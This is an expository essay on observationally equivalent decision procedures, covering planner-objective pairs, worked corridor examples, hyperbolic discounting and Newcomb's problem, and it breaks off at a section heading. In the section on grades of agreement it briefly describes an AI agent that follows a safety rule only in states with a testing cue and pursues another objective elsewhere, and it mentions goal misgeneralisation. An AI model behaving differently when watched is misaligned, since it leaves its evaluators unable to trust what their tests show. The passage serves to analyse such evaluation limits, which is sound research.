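# Decision procedures that act alike on observed situations and differently elsewhere

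## What does it mean for two decision procedures to be observationally equivalent?

Two decision procedures are observationally equivalent when they produce the same behaviour in every situation observed so far. They may have different aims or reach their choices by different means, but an observer who sees only the behaviour cannot tell which procedure produced it. The two may behave differently when circumstances change. The term comes from econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates models from data. Psychologists who study habit and researchers who test artificial intelligence now face the same problem, because they have to predict behaviour in conditions they have not yet observed.

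### A commuter and two roads

For 200 working days, a woman has driven to work over a bridge, which takes 20 minutes, instead of on the ring road, which takes 30. She may compare the two routes each morning and pick the faster one, or she may have compared them once, years ago, and now turn left at the junction out of habit. The 200 days fit both explanations equally well. Then the city closes the bridge for repairs, and she hears about it on the morning radio. If she compares the routes, she will turn right for the ring road, but if she drives from habit, she will turn left and have to turn back at the barrier.

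The usual vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning, the theory of how a system can learn to choose actions that bring it reward. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, build it from four quantities. A *state* is the agent's situation at the moment of choice, such as the commuter sitting at the junction at ten past eight. An *action* is something she can do there, such as turning left. The *transitions*, or dynamics, determine which state follows, sometimes partly by chance. The *reward*, or utility, is the immediate worth of a state, which for a driver in a hurry might be minus one for each minute on the road. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives her action in each state. A *trajectory* is one complete run through states and actions, such as home, junction, left turn, bridge, car park.

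Rewards arrive at different times, so an agent also needs a way to add them up. It can multiply each reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* defines long-run value this way. Suppose that trying a back road would add ten minutes to the commuter's trip today and save her two minutes on every later day. With γ = 0.9 per day, the savings are worth 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 18 minutes now, so the experiment is worthwhile. With γ = 0.8, they are worth 8 minutes, which is less than the ten she would lose.

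The *environment* consists of the states, actions and dynamics, but not the reward. It changes when any of the first three changes. Closing the bridge changes the dynamics, because a left turn no longer leads to work.

### Planner, objective and policy

A policy is a list of what the agent does, with no reasons attached. To bring the reasons in, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split the agent into two parts. The *objective* R is a reward function. The *planner* p is a function that takes an objective and returns a policy:

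π = p(R)

A planner and an objective together form a planner-objective pair, which is the formal version of a "decision procedure". The habitual commuter's planner returns "left at the junction" whatever the objective. The comparing commuter's planner works out the expected minutes and returns the better road. Another driver compares just as carefully but cares only about the view of the river, and she turns left too. She has the same planner as the comparing commuter but a different objective, and on an ordinary morning nobody at the junction could tell the two apart.

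The planner covers everything between the objective and the action, including the agent's beliefs, so the word is slightly misleading in suggesting foresight. A driver may care only about speed and reason without error, yet still turn left because she has never heard of a back road that takes 17 minutes. Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs, along with forgetfulness and limited planning, among the ways in which people depart from rationality. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats beliefs separately, as a "world model", and finds that behaviour only partly determines them. Either approach works as long as it includes beliefs somewhere, because two drivers with the same objective and equal powers of reasoning can act differently if they believe different things about the roads. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that if the planner p is unrestricted, then for any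 objective and any policy, some planner connects the two.

### The observed distribution

Let D be the *observed distribution*: the situations in which someone has recorded the agent's behaviour, with their frequencies. Its *support*, supp(D), is the set of states that have a positive probability under D. Two planner-objective pairs are observationally equivalent if

p₁(R₁)(s) = p₂(R₂)(s) for every state s in supp(D).

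If the policies involve chance, the equality applies to the probability of each action. The formula is silent about every state outside the support.

The observer has less control over D than one might think, because the agent's own actions help to determine it. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026), a paper on comparing AI agents by their conduct, writes the probability of a trajectory as a product. Some factors come from the policy (how likely is this action, given the history so far?) and the others from the environment (how likely is this next observation?). For two agents in the same environment the environment's factors cancel in the ratio:

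P₁(τ) / P₂(τ) = [π₁(a₀|h₀) / π₂(a₀|h₀)] × [π₁(a₁|h₁) / π₂(a₁|h₁)] × …

Here τ is the trajectory and hₜ is the history before action aₜ. If the two policies agree at every history that arises, the ratio is 1 for every trajectory that occurs, and the agents' records are statistically identical however long we observe them. For example, if a commuter always turns left and so never reaches the roundabout on the ring road, we can't learn what she would do there by watching her ordinary commute.

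A real record contains even less information than the distribution it is drawn from. A state that occurs on one day in a thousand is in the distribution's support, but 200 days of observation have an 82 per cent chance of missing it. Longer observation makes such rare states more likely to appear in the record, but it never adds states outside the support.

### Three grades of agreement

The weakest grade is agreement on visited states only, as in the formula above. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which an evaluator tests an agent on some of the states of an environment. Under one hypothesis, the agent follows a safety rule everywhere. Under another, it follows the rule in the tested states, where it receives a cue that goes with testing, and pursues a different objective in the rest. The evaluator's data are the same under both hypotheses. *Norms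 at a Price* (2026) points out that if two policies produce the same distribution of trajectories on the support of the training data, the training process also scores them equally and makes the same updates for both. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore possible, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues an objective other than the one it was trained on.

Two decision procedures are equivalent in a stronger sense if they agree in every state of one environment. An observer testing for this would need to put a commuter at any junction in the city, at any hour, and note which way she turns. One commuter might have memorised the fastest turn at every junction, while another works it out each time from a map in her head. They make the same turns everywhere until the city changes its roads and the memorised turns go out of date.

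The strongest grade is agreement in every environment. To state it, one has to give the planner a second input, the environment M, about which the agent may know more or less:

p₁(R₁, M)(s) = p₂(R₂, M)(s) for every environment M and every state s.

M has to be broad here. It includes the roads, what the agent hears about them, how long she has to think, and conditions such as thirst that change how much she values an outcome. Two procedures that agree in this strongest sense would act the same in every situation, whereas the two weaker grades of agreement allow them to diverge later. A driver who minimises minutes and a driver who minimises seconds agree in this sense, as do any two perfect maximisers whose rewards differ only by a positive multiple. Armstrong and Mindermann consider that sort of ambiguity harmless, since rescaling a reward this way doesn't change the order of preferences.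 Nobody has observed an agent in every environment, so a claim of full equivalence has to rest on a proof or an assumption.

The line between the two weaker grades depends on how much the modeller includes in a state. If the state includes whether the bridge is open, the closure is an unvisited state of the old environment; otherwise it is a change in the dynamics, though the commuter's problem is the same in both cases.

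### The term in econometrics

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, applied the term "observationally equivalent" to "structures", each a set of equations with definite numbers and a distribution for the unobserved random shocks. Two structures are equivalent if they imply the same distribution for the variables the model explains, for all values of the variables it takes as given. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, wrote this for structures S and S* as H(y|S) = H(y|S*) for all y, where H is the distribution of the observed variables y.

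Koopmans's first example is a market in which an economist sees only prices and quantities. A prankster adds two-thirds of the true demand equation to one-third of the true supply equation and presents the sum as the demand equation. Suppose that a one-pound rise in price cuts demand by three units and raises supply by three. In the false equation, the same rise cuts demand by only one unit. Every observation satisfies the false equation because it satisfies both true equations. If the model places no further restrictions on the shocks, even unlimited data cannot distinguish the false demand equation from the true one.

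Koopmans's condition is stricter than agreement on visited states because it covers all possible values of the outside variables, including those absent from the data. Economists nevertheless ended up looking for changes of regime. Sargent (1976), in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, concluded that evidence from a single estimation period could never settle a dispute between two schools of thought on policy rules. Beyer and Farmer (2003), in *Identifying the Monetary Transmission Mechanism using Structural Breaks*, followed up on his remark. They used shifts in policy, such as the one in 1979 when Paul Volcker became head of the US Federal Reserve, to estimate relationships that a stable period would have left undetermined.

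### Changes that can expose a difference

The simplest change is to put the agent in a state it has not visited. Psychologists have done this with rats in plus-shaped mazes since the middle of the last century. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes a version in which, during training, a rat always starts from the north arm and finds food in the west arm. The rat can learn either to turn right or to go to the food's location, and its behavior during training is the same in both cases. The experimenter then starts the rat from the south arm. A rat that has learned the turn goes right, into the east arm, while a rat that has learned the location goes left, into the west arm.

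Changing the dynamics, for example by closing the bridge, exposes an agent that chooses according to how actions used to turn out. Another test changes the value of an outcome instead. For example, the roads stay the same, but the commuter's employer stops caring when she arrives, so she no longer gains anything from speed. Dolan and Dayan describe the laboratory form of this test. An animal learns to press a lever for food, the experimenter makes the food unpalatable, and the animal gets another chance to press. The experimenter gives no food during the test, so the animal cannot learn during it that pressing now brings unpalatable food. Psychologists call the behaviour goal-directed if the animal presses less, and a habit if it keeps pressing as before. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that when the procedure fails to devalue the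 outcome properly, researchers mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

Changing the rewards and changing the transitions between states are separate tests, because a procedure can adapt to one change and not the other. The successor representation, for example, stores how often the agent can expect to visit every other state after each state, and combines these expectations with the current rewards. According to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, a simple learner of this type adapts when rewards change but cannot replan when transitions change, because its stored expectations are then wrong. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that tests people with both changes. Participants learn two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. Later they see only the second half of each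 sequence, with either the rewards or the final images swapped, and then say which opening image they prefer. Either swap should reverse the preference. If someone reverses it after only one of the swaps, the two results together show more about their procedure than either would alone.

Agents who have behaved alike can start to behave differently when their information changes, even if the world returns to exactly what it was. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike on the London Underground closed 171 of its 270 stations for at least part of the time. By 7 February every station was open again. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card data to follow 6,946 commuters who had made the same morning journey on all ten working days before the strike. A commuter on the best route and one who merely believed she was on it would have had the same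 record over those ten days. On 14 February, the last working day of the data, the share making a different journey was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had left their usual route during the strike than among those who had not. That figure may include some people who changed route for other reasons, but other ways of deciding whom the strike had affected also give gaps in the same direction, of 1.2 to 2.8 points. The network was the same as before and the commuters presumably still wanted a quick journey, so the natural explanation is that what they knew had changed. Larcom and colleagues also found a stronger effect where the Tube map distorts distances more.

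The last change is to the computing budget, the time and effort that an agent can spend on a choice. Dolan and Dayan describe habits as automatic and needing little computation, and goal-directed choice as slow and needing a lot. A driver who looks at only two roads because she is short of time behaves like one who would never look at a third. If both have an hour and a good map, only the first finds the 17-minute back road. Cutting the budget can instead hide a difference. On the morning the bridge closes, a driver who normally compares routes but has no time to think may turn left out of routine, and an observer would conclude that she usually drives by habit.

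## What does the divergence look like in small worked cases?

An observer can only guess at a commuter's reasons, but in a small artificial problem we can write down each agent's planner and objective, check that the agents behave alike in the observed situations, and calculate where their behavior will differ.

### Four agents in a corridor

A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right. An agent moves one cell left or right at each step, and stays where it is if it pushes against a wall. Entering cell 4, the goal, gives the only reward, which is 1, and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9. Cell 3 is one move from the goal, so its value is 1. Each additional move needed to reach the goal multiplies the value by 0.9, so cells 2, 1 and 0 have values of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729.

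Four agents use the corridor:

- F, for "full", searches its map to any depth and takes the route with the highest discounted reward.
- D, for "depth", searches the same map for the same reward, but only four moves ahead.
- G, for "greedy", looks one move ahead. It carries a list of the four cell values and gives each move a score: the reward, plus 0.9 times the stored value of the next cell, minus the stored value of the present cell. The goal counts as 0, because nothing follows it.
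- T, for "table", looks up its cell in a table where every entry is "right", including the default entry for cells not on the list.

All four agents go right from every cell. F finds the goal from anywhere, and so does D, since cell 0 is exactly four moves away. G goes right because right scores higher than left in every cell. In cell 2, right scores 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, while left scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. In cell 3, right scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and left scores 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. In the other two cells, right also scores 0 and left scores less. An observer who tested the agents in every cell, as often as she liked, would record the same policy for all four.

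F and D have the same objective but different planners. T's planner ignores the objective, like the planner of the commuter who drives from habit. G has both a different reward and a different planner, and its reward comes from a theorem.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that the best policy stays the same if you assign each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Each later state's potential is added on one move and subtracted on the next with the same discount, so over a whole run only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy. G uses the cell values as potentials. Starting from cell 0, F collects 0.729 in all and G's four scores add up to 0, a difference equal to the potential of cell 0.

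The theorem is about agents that maximise the total over a run. G maximises one move at a time, which works in the old corridor because its stored values already sum up the rest of the run correctly.

#### Test A: a blocked route

Suppose we build a wall between cells 2 and 3, add a door at the left end of the corridor so that going left from cell 0 enters the goal, and start each agent in cell 2. F and D have the new map, so they go left and reach the goal in three moves, for a value of 0.81. For G, going left still scores −0.171. Pushing against the wall leaves it in cell 2 and scores 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. The second score is higher, so G keeps pushing, and T also pushes.

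The same building work splits the agents two against two from cell 2 but three against one from cell 0. In cell 0, G can see the door, which scores 1 + 0 − 0.729 = 0.271, and it walks out along with F and D, while T goes right.

G goes wrong in cell 2 because of its planner, not its reward. A planner that added up the same scores over whole runs would go left, because the three moves to the door total −0.171 − 0.139 + 0.220 = −0.09, while pushing the wall for ever totals −0.9. This works only if the scores take account of where each move now leads. If each action instead kept its score from the old corridor, "right in cell 2" would still score 0 although it no longer leads anywhere, and every move to the left would still have a negative score, so even a perfect planner would push the wall for ever.

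Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this is a general risk in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour by assuming a planner. If the inferred reward contains potentials computed under the old dynamics, it can stop being equivalent to the true reward when the dynamics change. In their version of Test A, a simulated point learned to reach a target in a small maze by going through a gap on the left of a wall. They inferred a reward from its runs, moved the gap to the right, and trained a new agent on the inferred reward. Agents trained on rewards that depended on both state and action took the old path, which was now blocked. Of the methods they tried, only theirs, with the reward restricted to state alone, consistently got the new agent to the target.

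They also trained a four-legged simulated "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8 on average, one trained on the inferred state-only reward scored 130.3, and one trained on the true reward scored 315.5.

#### Test B: a goal that costs something

Now the corridor is back to normal, but entering the goal gives a reward of −1. This is like spoiling the food that a rat has learned to work for. The agents start in cell 0. F and D never enter the goal, and T walks straight in. G goes as far as cell 3, where entering the goal now scores −1 + 0 − 1 = −2 and going left scores −0.19, so it turns back. In cell 2, going right still scores 0 for G, so it returns to cell 3 and keeps moving between the two cells forever.

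*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the theorem on potentials does not require the additions for single moves round a loop, such as this shuttling, to be zero. Some can even be positive. The theorem fixes their discounted sum over the whole run, so a planner that evaluates whole runs can't gain by looping, but G never evaluates a whole run.

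In Test B, whether an observer can tell F and D from G depends on how F and D break ties, which has nothing to do with their aims. Every way of staying out of the goal is worth 0 to F and D, so they have no preference between left and right until they are in cell 3. If they break ties by tossing a coin, they wander, and an observer can usually tell them from G within a few dozen moves. If they break ties by going right, they move back and forth between cells 2 and 3 exactly as G does, so the observer can't tell them apart.

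#### Test C: a longer corridor

The corridor now has ten cells, 0 to 9, with the start in cell 0 and a reward of 1 at the far end again. F goes right because the reward, nine moves away, is still worth 0.9⁸ = 0.43. T also goes right. D searches four moves ahead and finds no reward, so it rates both directions equally. If it then moves left or right with equal probability, it takes 30 moves on average to reach cell 5, where the goal is four moves away, and goes straight to the goal from there.

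G goes right as far as cell 3 and then needs a value for cell 4, which is now an ordinary cell. G has no value for that cell, and its description doesn't specify what to do without one. It turns back if it treats unknown cells as worth 0 and goes on if it treats them as worth more than 0.9.

D's random choices make it hard to compare cleanly with F, but adding a small reward solves this. Suppose a door at the left end of the long corridor gives a reward of 0.1 and ends the run. D takes the 0.1 because it finds no better option, while F passes it up for an option worth 0.43.

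| Agent | Test A: wall and new door, start in cell 2 | Test B: goal pays −1 | Test C: ten cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Goes left to the door | Never enters the goal | Goes right |
| D | Goes left to the door | Never enters the goal | Has no preference until cell 5 |
| G | Pushes the wall | Turns back at cell 3 | Goes right to cell 3, then lacks stored values |
| T | Pushes the wall | Enters the goal | Goes right |

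The three tests together separate all four agents, but no single test does. Test A separates F and D from G and T, Test B separates G from T, and Test C separates F from D. F and D act alike in Tests A and B, and F and T act alike in Test C. If we leave out any one test, some pair of agents either acts alike in the other two or differs only in how they settle a tie or fill in a missing value. A single choice between left and right can sort agents into at most two groups, so a test that separated all four would need several moves.

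An observer should also look at the first few moves, because an agent may learn during the test. G's score is the quantity that *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* calls the prediction error, which a simple learner uses to correct its stored values. Suppose that after each push in Test A, G added half the score to the stored value of cell 2. That value would fall from 0.9 to 0.855, then 0.812, then 0.772, and G would turn left on its fourth move. Planners that recompute from an up-to-date map go left at once, so they clearly differ from G on the first move, but the difference starts to become less clear on the fourth.

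### The gym member who goes home

Looking only four moves ahead, as D does, is also an unusual form of discounting, which multiplies rewards by 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and by 0 after that. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents that weight later rewards by any rule. The usual rule, exponential discounting, uses a constant discount factor. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Behavioural scientists have collected considerable evidence that hyperbolic discounting fits people and other animals better than exponential discounting does.

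Their main example uses k = 1. At the start, an agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (reward 0). If it buys the membership, it reaches the gym, where it can exercise (reward −16) or go home (reward 0). If it exercises, it then enjoys the benefits (reward 30).

At the start, the three rewards have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. This is the best option, since going home is worth 0 and buying a membership only to go home is worth −1. Once the agent is at the gym, exercise has a weight of 1 and enjoyment a weight of 1/2. Exercising is now worth −16 + 15 = −1, while going home is worth 0. The agent's information and rewards haven't changed, but it now prefers going home to carrying out the plan.

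How a good planner should handle this isn't obvious, and Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent. A *resolute* agent sticks to the preferences it had at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises. A *naive* agent takes the first step of whichever plan looks best at each moment, without considering whether it will follow through, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it would go home from the gym, which makes buying worth −1 to it and going straight home worth 0, so it never buys.

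Suppose an observer watches only at the gym. The naive agent arrives and goes home. The sophisticated agent never comes on its own, but if a friend gives it a membership, it goes home too. To tell the two apart, the observer would have to watch the earlier choice, when the naive agent buys a membership and the sophisticated agent does not.

The resolute agent is harder to predict because its behavior at the gym depends on when its plan began. If it bought the membership one step earlier, exercising is worth −8 + 10 = 2 by its original weights, so it exercises. If it starts at the gym with a gift membership, it has no earlier plan to keep to, and it goes home like the others. Skalse and Abate show this dependence on time more clearly with a choice between a reward of 2 at once and a reward of 3 one step later. A resolute agent that faces the choice at the start takes the 2, since 3/2 is less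 than 2. If it faces the same choice two steps into a run, it takes the 3, since 2/3 is less than 3/4. An observer has to include the time in the state to predict such an agent.

The three planners that differ under hyperbolic discounting are equivalent under exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that, in every environment, an exponential discounter's policy is resolute exactly when it is naive, exactly when it is sophisticated, and exactly when it is optimal in the ordinary sense. This is because delaying two plans by n steps multiplies both their values by γⁿ, so their order stays the same. Exponential weights are the only ones that guarantee this, a result Skalse and Abate credit to earlier work.

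#### A copy with different rewards

Given the rewards in the gym example, no exponential discounter buys a membership and then goes home. It would pay for the membership only as part of a plan to exercise, and if that plan was worthwhile before it paid, it is still worthwhile afterwards. But an observer who doesn't know the rewards can't conclude that anyone who buys and then goes home must have preferences that change over time.

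Suppose an agent does not discount at all and has rewards of 1 for buying the membership, perhaps because it likes having the card, −16 for exercise, 10 for the enjoyment and 0 for going home. Buying and going home is worth 1, buying and exercising is worth 1 − 16 + 10 = −5, and going straight home is worth 0. The agent therefore buys the membership and goes home, as it planned from the start. It makes the same choice as the naive hyperbolic agent at every step of the problem, so observing their behavior in this environment cannot distinguish them, however long we watch.

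A change in the dynamics can make the two agents act differently. Suppose the enjoyment arrives at the same step as the exercise. Exercising at the gym is then worth −16 + 30 = 14 to the naive agent, so it exercises, but −16 + 10 = −6 to the copy, so it goes home. The agents would also act differently if the gym closed but memberships were still on sale. The naive agent would stop buying them, and the copy would continue.

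The difference would matter to anyone who wanted to help. A personal trainer who holds the naive agent to its plan gives it what it wanted when it bought the membership, but the same trainer would leave the copy worse off by 6.

#### Inferring the rewards

The copy fools an observer who is unsure how the agent discounts. Skalse and Abate examine how much an observer who knows the planner can work out about the rewards. They use slightly random versions of their agents, which choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value as the agent calculates it and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. Such an agent reveals more than a deterministic one, because its choice probabilities show how much better one action is than another.

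Adding the same number to the value of every action in a state does not change the action probabilities there, so the probabilities do not fully determine the values. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only ambiguity for the naive and sophisticated agents, so two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when their action values differ by a number that depends only on the state. They leave open the exact result for resolute agents.

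This ambiguity matters when an observer wants to use the inferred rewards with a different planner, for example to work out what would be best for a hyperbolic discounter if she were more patient, but not when the observer only wants to predict the same agent in the same environment. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment where runs have a limited length, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in the observed agent but different behaviour in an agent with another discount function. The exception is when the two discount functions fall by the same ratio over the first step.

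We can build such a rival in the gym example by changing the reward for buying from −1 to 14, changing the reward for exercise from −16 to −46, and giving going home from the gym a reward of −30. At the gym, exercising is now worth −46 + 15 = −31 to the naive agent and going home is worth −30, so going home is still better by 1. At the start, buying is worth 14 − 23 + 10 = 1 and going home is worth 0, as before. The naive agent therefore behaves as it did, but a patient agent, which does not discount, behaves differently under the two sets of rewards. It goes to the gym with the original rewards, because buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, and stays at home with the rival rewards, because the same plan is worth 14 − 46 + 30 = −2.

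Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone may not be enough to capture the preferences of agents like these, even with unlimited data. Their theorem proves that a rival exists but doesn't show that it is likely. A person who gets 14 from buying a gym membership and loses 30 by leaving the gym would be rather odd. An observer with grounds to rule out such rewards can infer more, but those grounds have to come from something other than the observed choices.

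### Newcomb's problem

Two planners can have the same objective, the same beliefs and unlimited foresight, and still differ in how they use probabilities to evaluate an action. Philosophers have studied one such pair at length.

Both planners value an act by averaging the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The evidential planner weights each outcome by its probability given that she performs the act, treating the act as evidence about the outcome. The causal planner weights each outcome by how probable it would be if she performed the act, counting only what the act would bring about. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the evidential planner looks for auspicious acts and the causal planner looks for efficacious ones.

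When an act is a sign of a good outcome, it is usually because the act helps bring that outcome about. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She has a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 per cent chance if she doesn't. Passing after studying is worth 1 to her and failing after studying −8, while passing without studying is worth 5 and failing without it −2. The expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. If studying causes the difference in her chances, a causal reasoner gets the same figures as an evidential one, and both choose studying.

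Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) state in *Functional Decision Theory* that the two planners agree whenever every correlation between the act and the rest of the agent's model of the world comes from the act's own effects. An observer could follow both planners through years of exams and shopping trips and never see them act differently.

The procedures differ in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box with $1,000 in it. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. Her predictions have been right 99 per cent of the time.

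For the evidential reasoner, taking one box is strong evidence that it is full:

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The evidential reasoner takes only the closed box. The causal reasoner takes both boxes because her choice can't change what is already in the closed one. If p is the probability that the closed box is full, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever p is.

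The two reasoners can choose differently even when the predictor is much less accurate than that. If the predictor is right with probability q, evidential reasoning values the two options equally at q = 0.5005. When the predictor tosses a coin, the evidential reasoner takes both boxes, just as the causal reasoner does. When the predictor is right 51% of the time, the evidential reasoner takes only one box, while the causal reasoner still takes both.

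Each planner's choice can be defended. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, philosophers have argued about the problem for more than 50 years without consensus. Defenders of one box observe that people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with a million. Defenders of two boxes argue that a friend who could see into the closed box would advise taking both, whether it was full or empty.

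The same textbook has a less fanciful case. The police hold two partners in crime separately. Each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Confessing shortens an agent's own sentence whatever her partner does, so a causal reasoner who cares only about her own sentence confesses. Now suppose the partners think alike, and the agent is 80 per cent sure that her partner will choose as she does. An evidential reasoner expects to serve 0.8 × 5 = 4 years if she confesses and 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4 years if she stays silent, so she stays silent. Among strangers, with only an even chance of choosing alike, she expects 2.5 years for confessing and 4.5 for silence, so she confesses too. The two reasoners choose differently only when the probability of choosing alike is above two-thirds, so an observer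 who had seen them play only against strangers would have no evidence of the difference.

#### A third planner

Yudkowsky and Soares defend another approach, functional decision theory. An agent who follows it asks which output of her own decision procedure would have the best results, taking into account that an accurate predictor is in effect working through the same procedure. She and the evidential reasoner both take one box in Newcomb's problem, so their choices there don't distinguish them.

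A different problem separates evidential decision theory from the causal and functional theories. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 per cent of those who have it a fatal cancer. Without the lesion, 1 per cent get the cancer. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth 1,000,000. The evidential reasoner calculates an expected value of 990,000 for refraining and 11,000 for smoking, so she refrains. The causal reasoner smokes because smoking does her no harm. The follower of functional decision theory also smokes, because the lesion is not a prediction of her choice or a copy of her reasoning.

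In a third problem, the closed box is transparent, and the predictor puts the million in it only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing the million. An evidential reasoner who sees the million has nothing more to learn from her own choice, so she takes both boxes, as does the causal reasoner. The agent Yudkowsky and Soares describe is the only one of the three who would leave the $1,000. Each of these problems offers only two options, so none can distinguish all three agents by itself, but any two of the problems together can.

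*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets an exercise that shows another difference. Before the agent chooses, the predictor threatens to open the closed box unless she pays a tenth of the million. The evidential reasoner should pay, because if she saw inside the closed box, she would take both boxes, and people who take both usually find it empty. The causal reasoner takes both boxes whether or not she has seen inside, so she has no reason to pay.

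Even a clear difference in behaviour doesn't identify the planner for certain. Some evidential theorists reply to the smoking problem that an agent with the lesion would notice her craving. The craving would already be evidence of the lesion, so smoking would add none, and she would smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares note that amendments of this kind can also lead an evidential reasoner to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as a causal reasoner does. Even without amendments, an evidential reasoner's choice depends on what she believes about herself. If she is already certain that she will take both boxes, she gives taking one a probability of zero, so she can't work out what taking one would be evidence for, and she takes both.

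## How many combinations of planner and objective fit the same behaviour?

We chose the four candidate agents in the corridor problem, but an observer who starts from the behaviour alone has many more to consider. In the five-cell corridor, an agent goes left or right in each of cells 0 to 3, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible policies. Suppose its objective is to reach the goal, to avoid it, or to stay near cell 2. A planner assigns one policy to each objective, so there are 16³ = 4,096 possible planners and 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 planner-objective pairs.

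The observer sees the agent go right from every cell. For each objective, this fixes one of the planner's three outputs and leaves 16² = 256 possible planners, so 768 pairs of planner and objective still fit. Because each objective has the same number of fitting planners, if the observer began by thinking all planners equally likely, she has learned nothing about what the agent wants.

### Any objective fits any policy

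Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, for any objective and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that objective. Their one-line proof uses a planner that returns the policy whatever reward function it receives. The theorem applies even to an observer who knows the environment and the agent's whole policy. She can already predict every action, so further observation would teach her nothing.

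The observer might try to weigh the candidates by probability instead. The probability of seeing π if the reward is R is the sum, over all planners, of each planner's probability times the probability that it turns R into π. To calculate this, she must first assign probabilities to the planners, and she can't get those from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's argument that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is" without an extra premise.

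This is a problem for anyone who wants to help the agent. The *regret* of a course of action is the best total reward available minus the total it obtains. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever a helper does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function. Comparing a reward function R with its negative shows why. If the highest and lowest totals available under R are H and L, and the helper obtains V, its regret is H − V under R and V − L under −R. These add up to H − L, the largest regret possible under either function, so at least one is half of that or more.

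*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar limit for choosing a single action. If two possible worlds produce the same archive of observations but call for different actions, any procedure's chances of success in the two worlds add up to at most 1. The procedure therefore fails half the time or more in at least one of them, however long the archive is.

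### Degenerate and negated pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann construct some of the rivals explicitly. Three of them, which they call degenerate, need nothing but the policy π:

- The *indifferent* planner returns π whatever the objective, and its reward is zero everywhere.
- The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function, R_π, gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
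- The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function is −R_π.

A fourth rival starts from a pair (p, R) that already fits. Any planner p has a negative, −p, defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to the negative reward gives (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) fits as well. It describes an agent that has the opposite objective and pursues it in exactly the wrong way.

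Agent F in the corridor, which searched its whole map for the highest discounted reward, has all four rivals:

| Pair | Planner | Objective | What would help the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Takes the route with the highest total | 1 for entering the goal | A shorter route to the goal |
| Indifferent | Goes right whatever the objective | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Greedy | Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for going right, 0 for left | More moves to the right |
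| Anti-greedy | Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going right, 0 for left | Fewer moves to the right |
| Negated | Takes the route with the lowest total | −1 for entering the goal | A wall in front of the goal |

The same software can fit both the original pair and the negated pair. Suppose a route finder contains the instruction "choose the road with the fewest minutes". We can describe it as a rational planner with the objective of minimising minutes, or as an anti-rational planner with the objective of maximising them.

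### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't remove them

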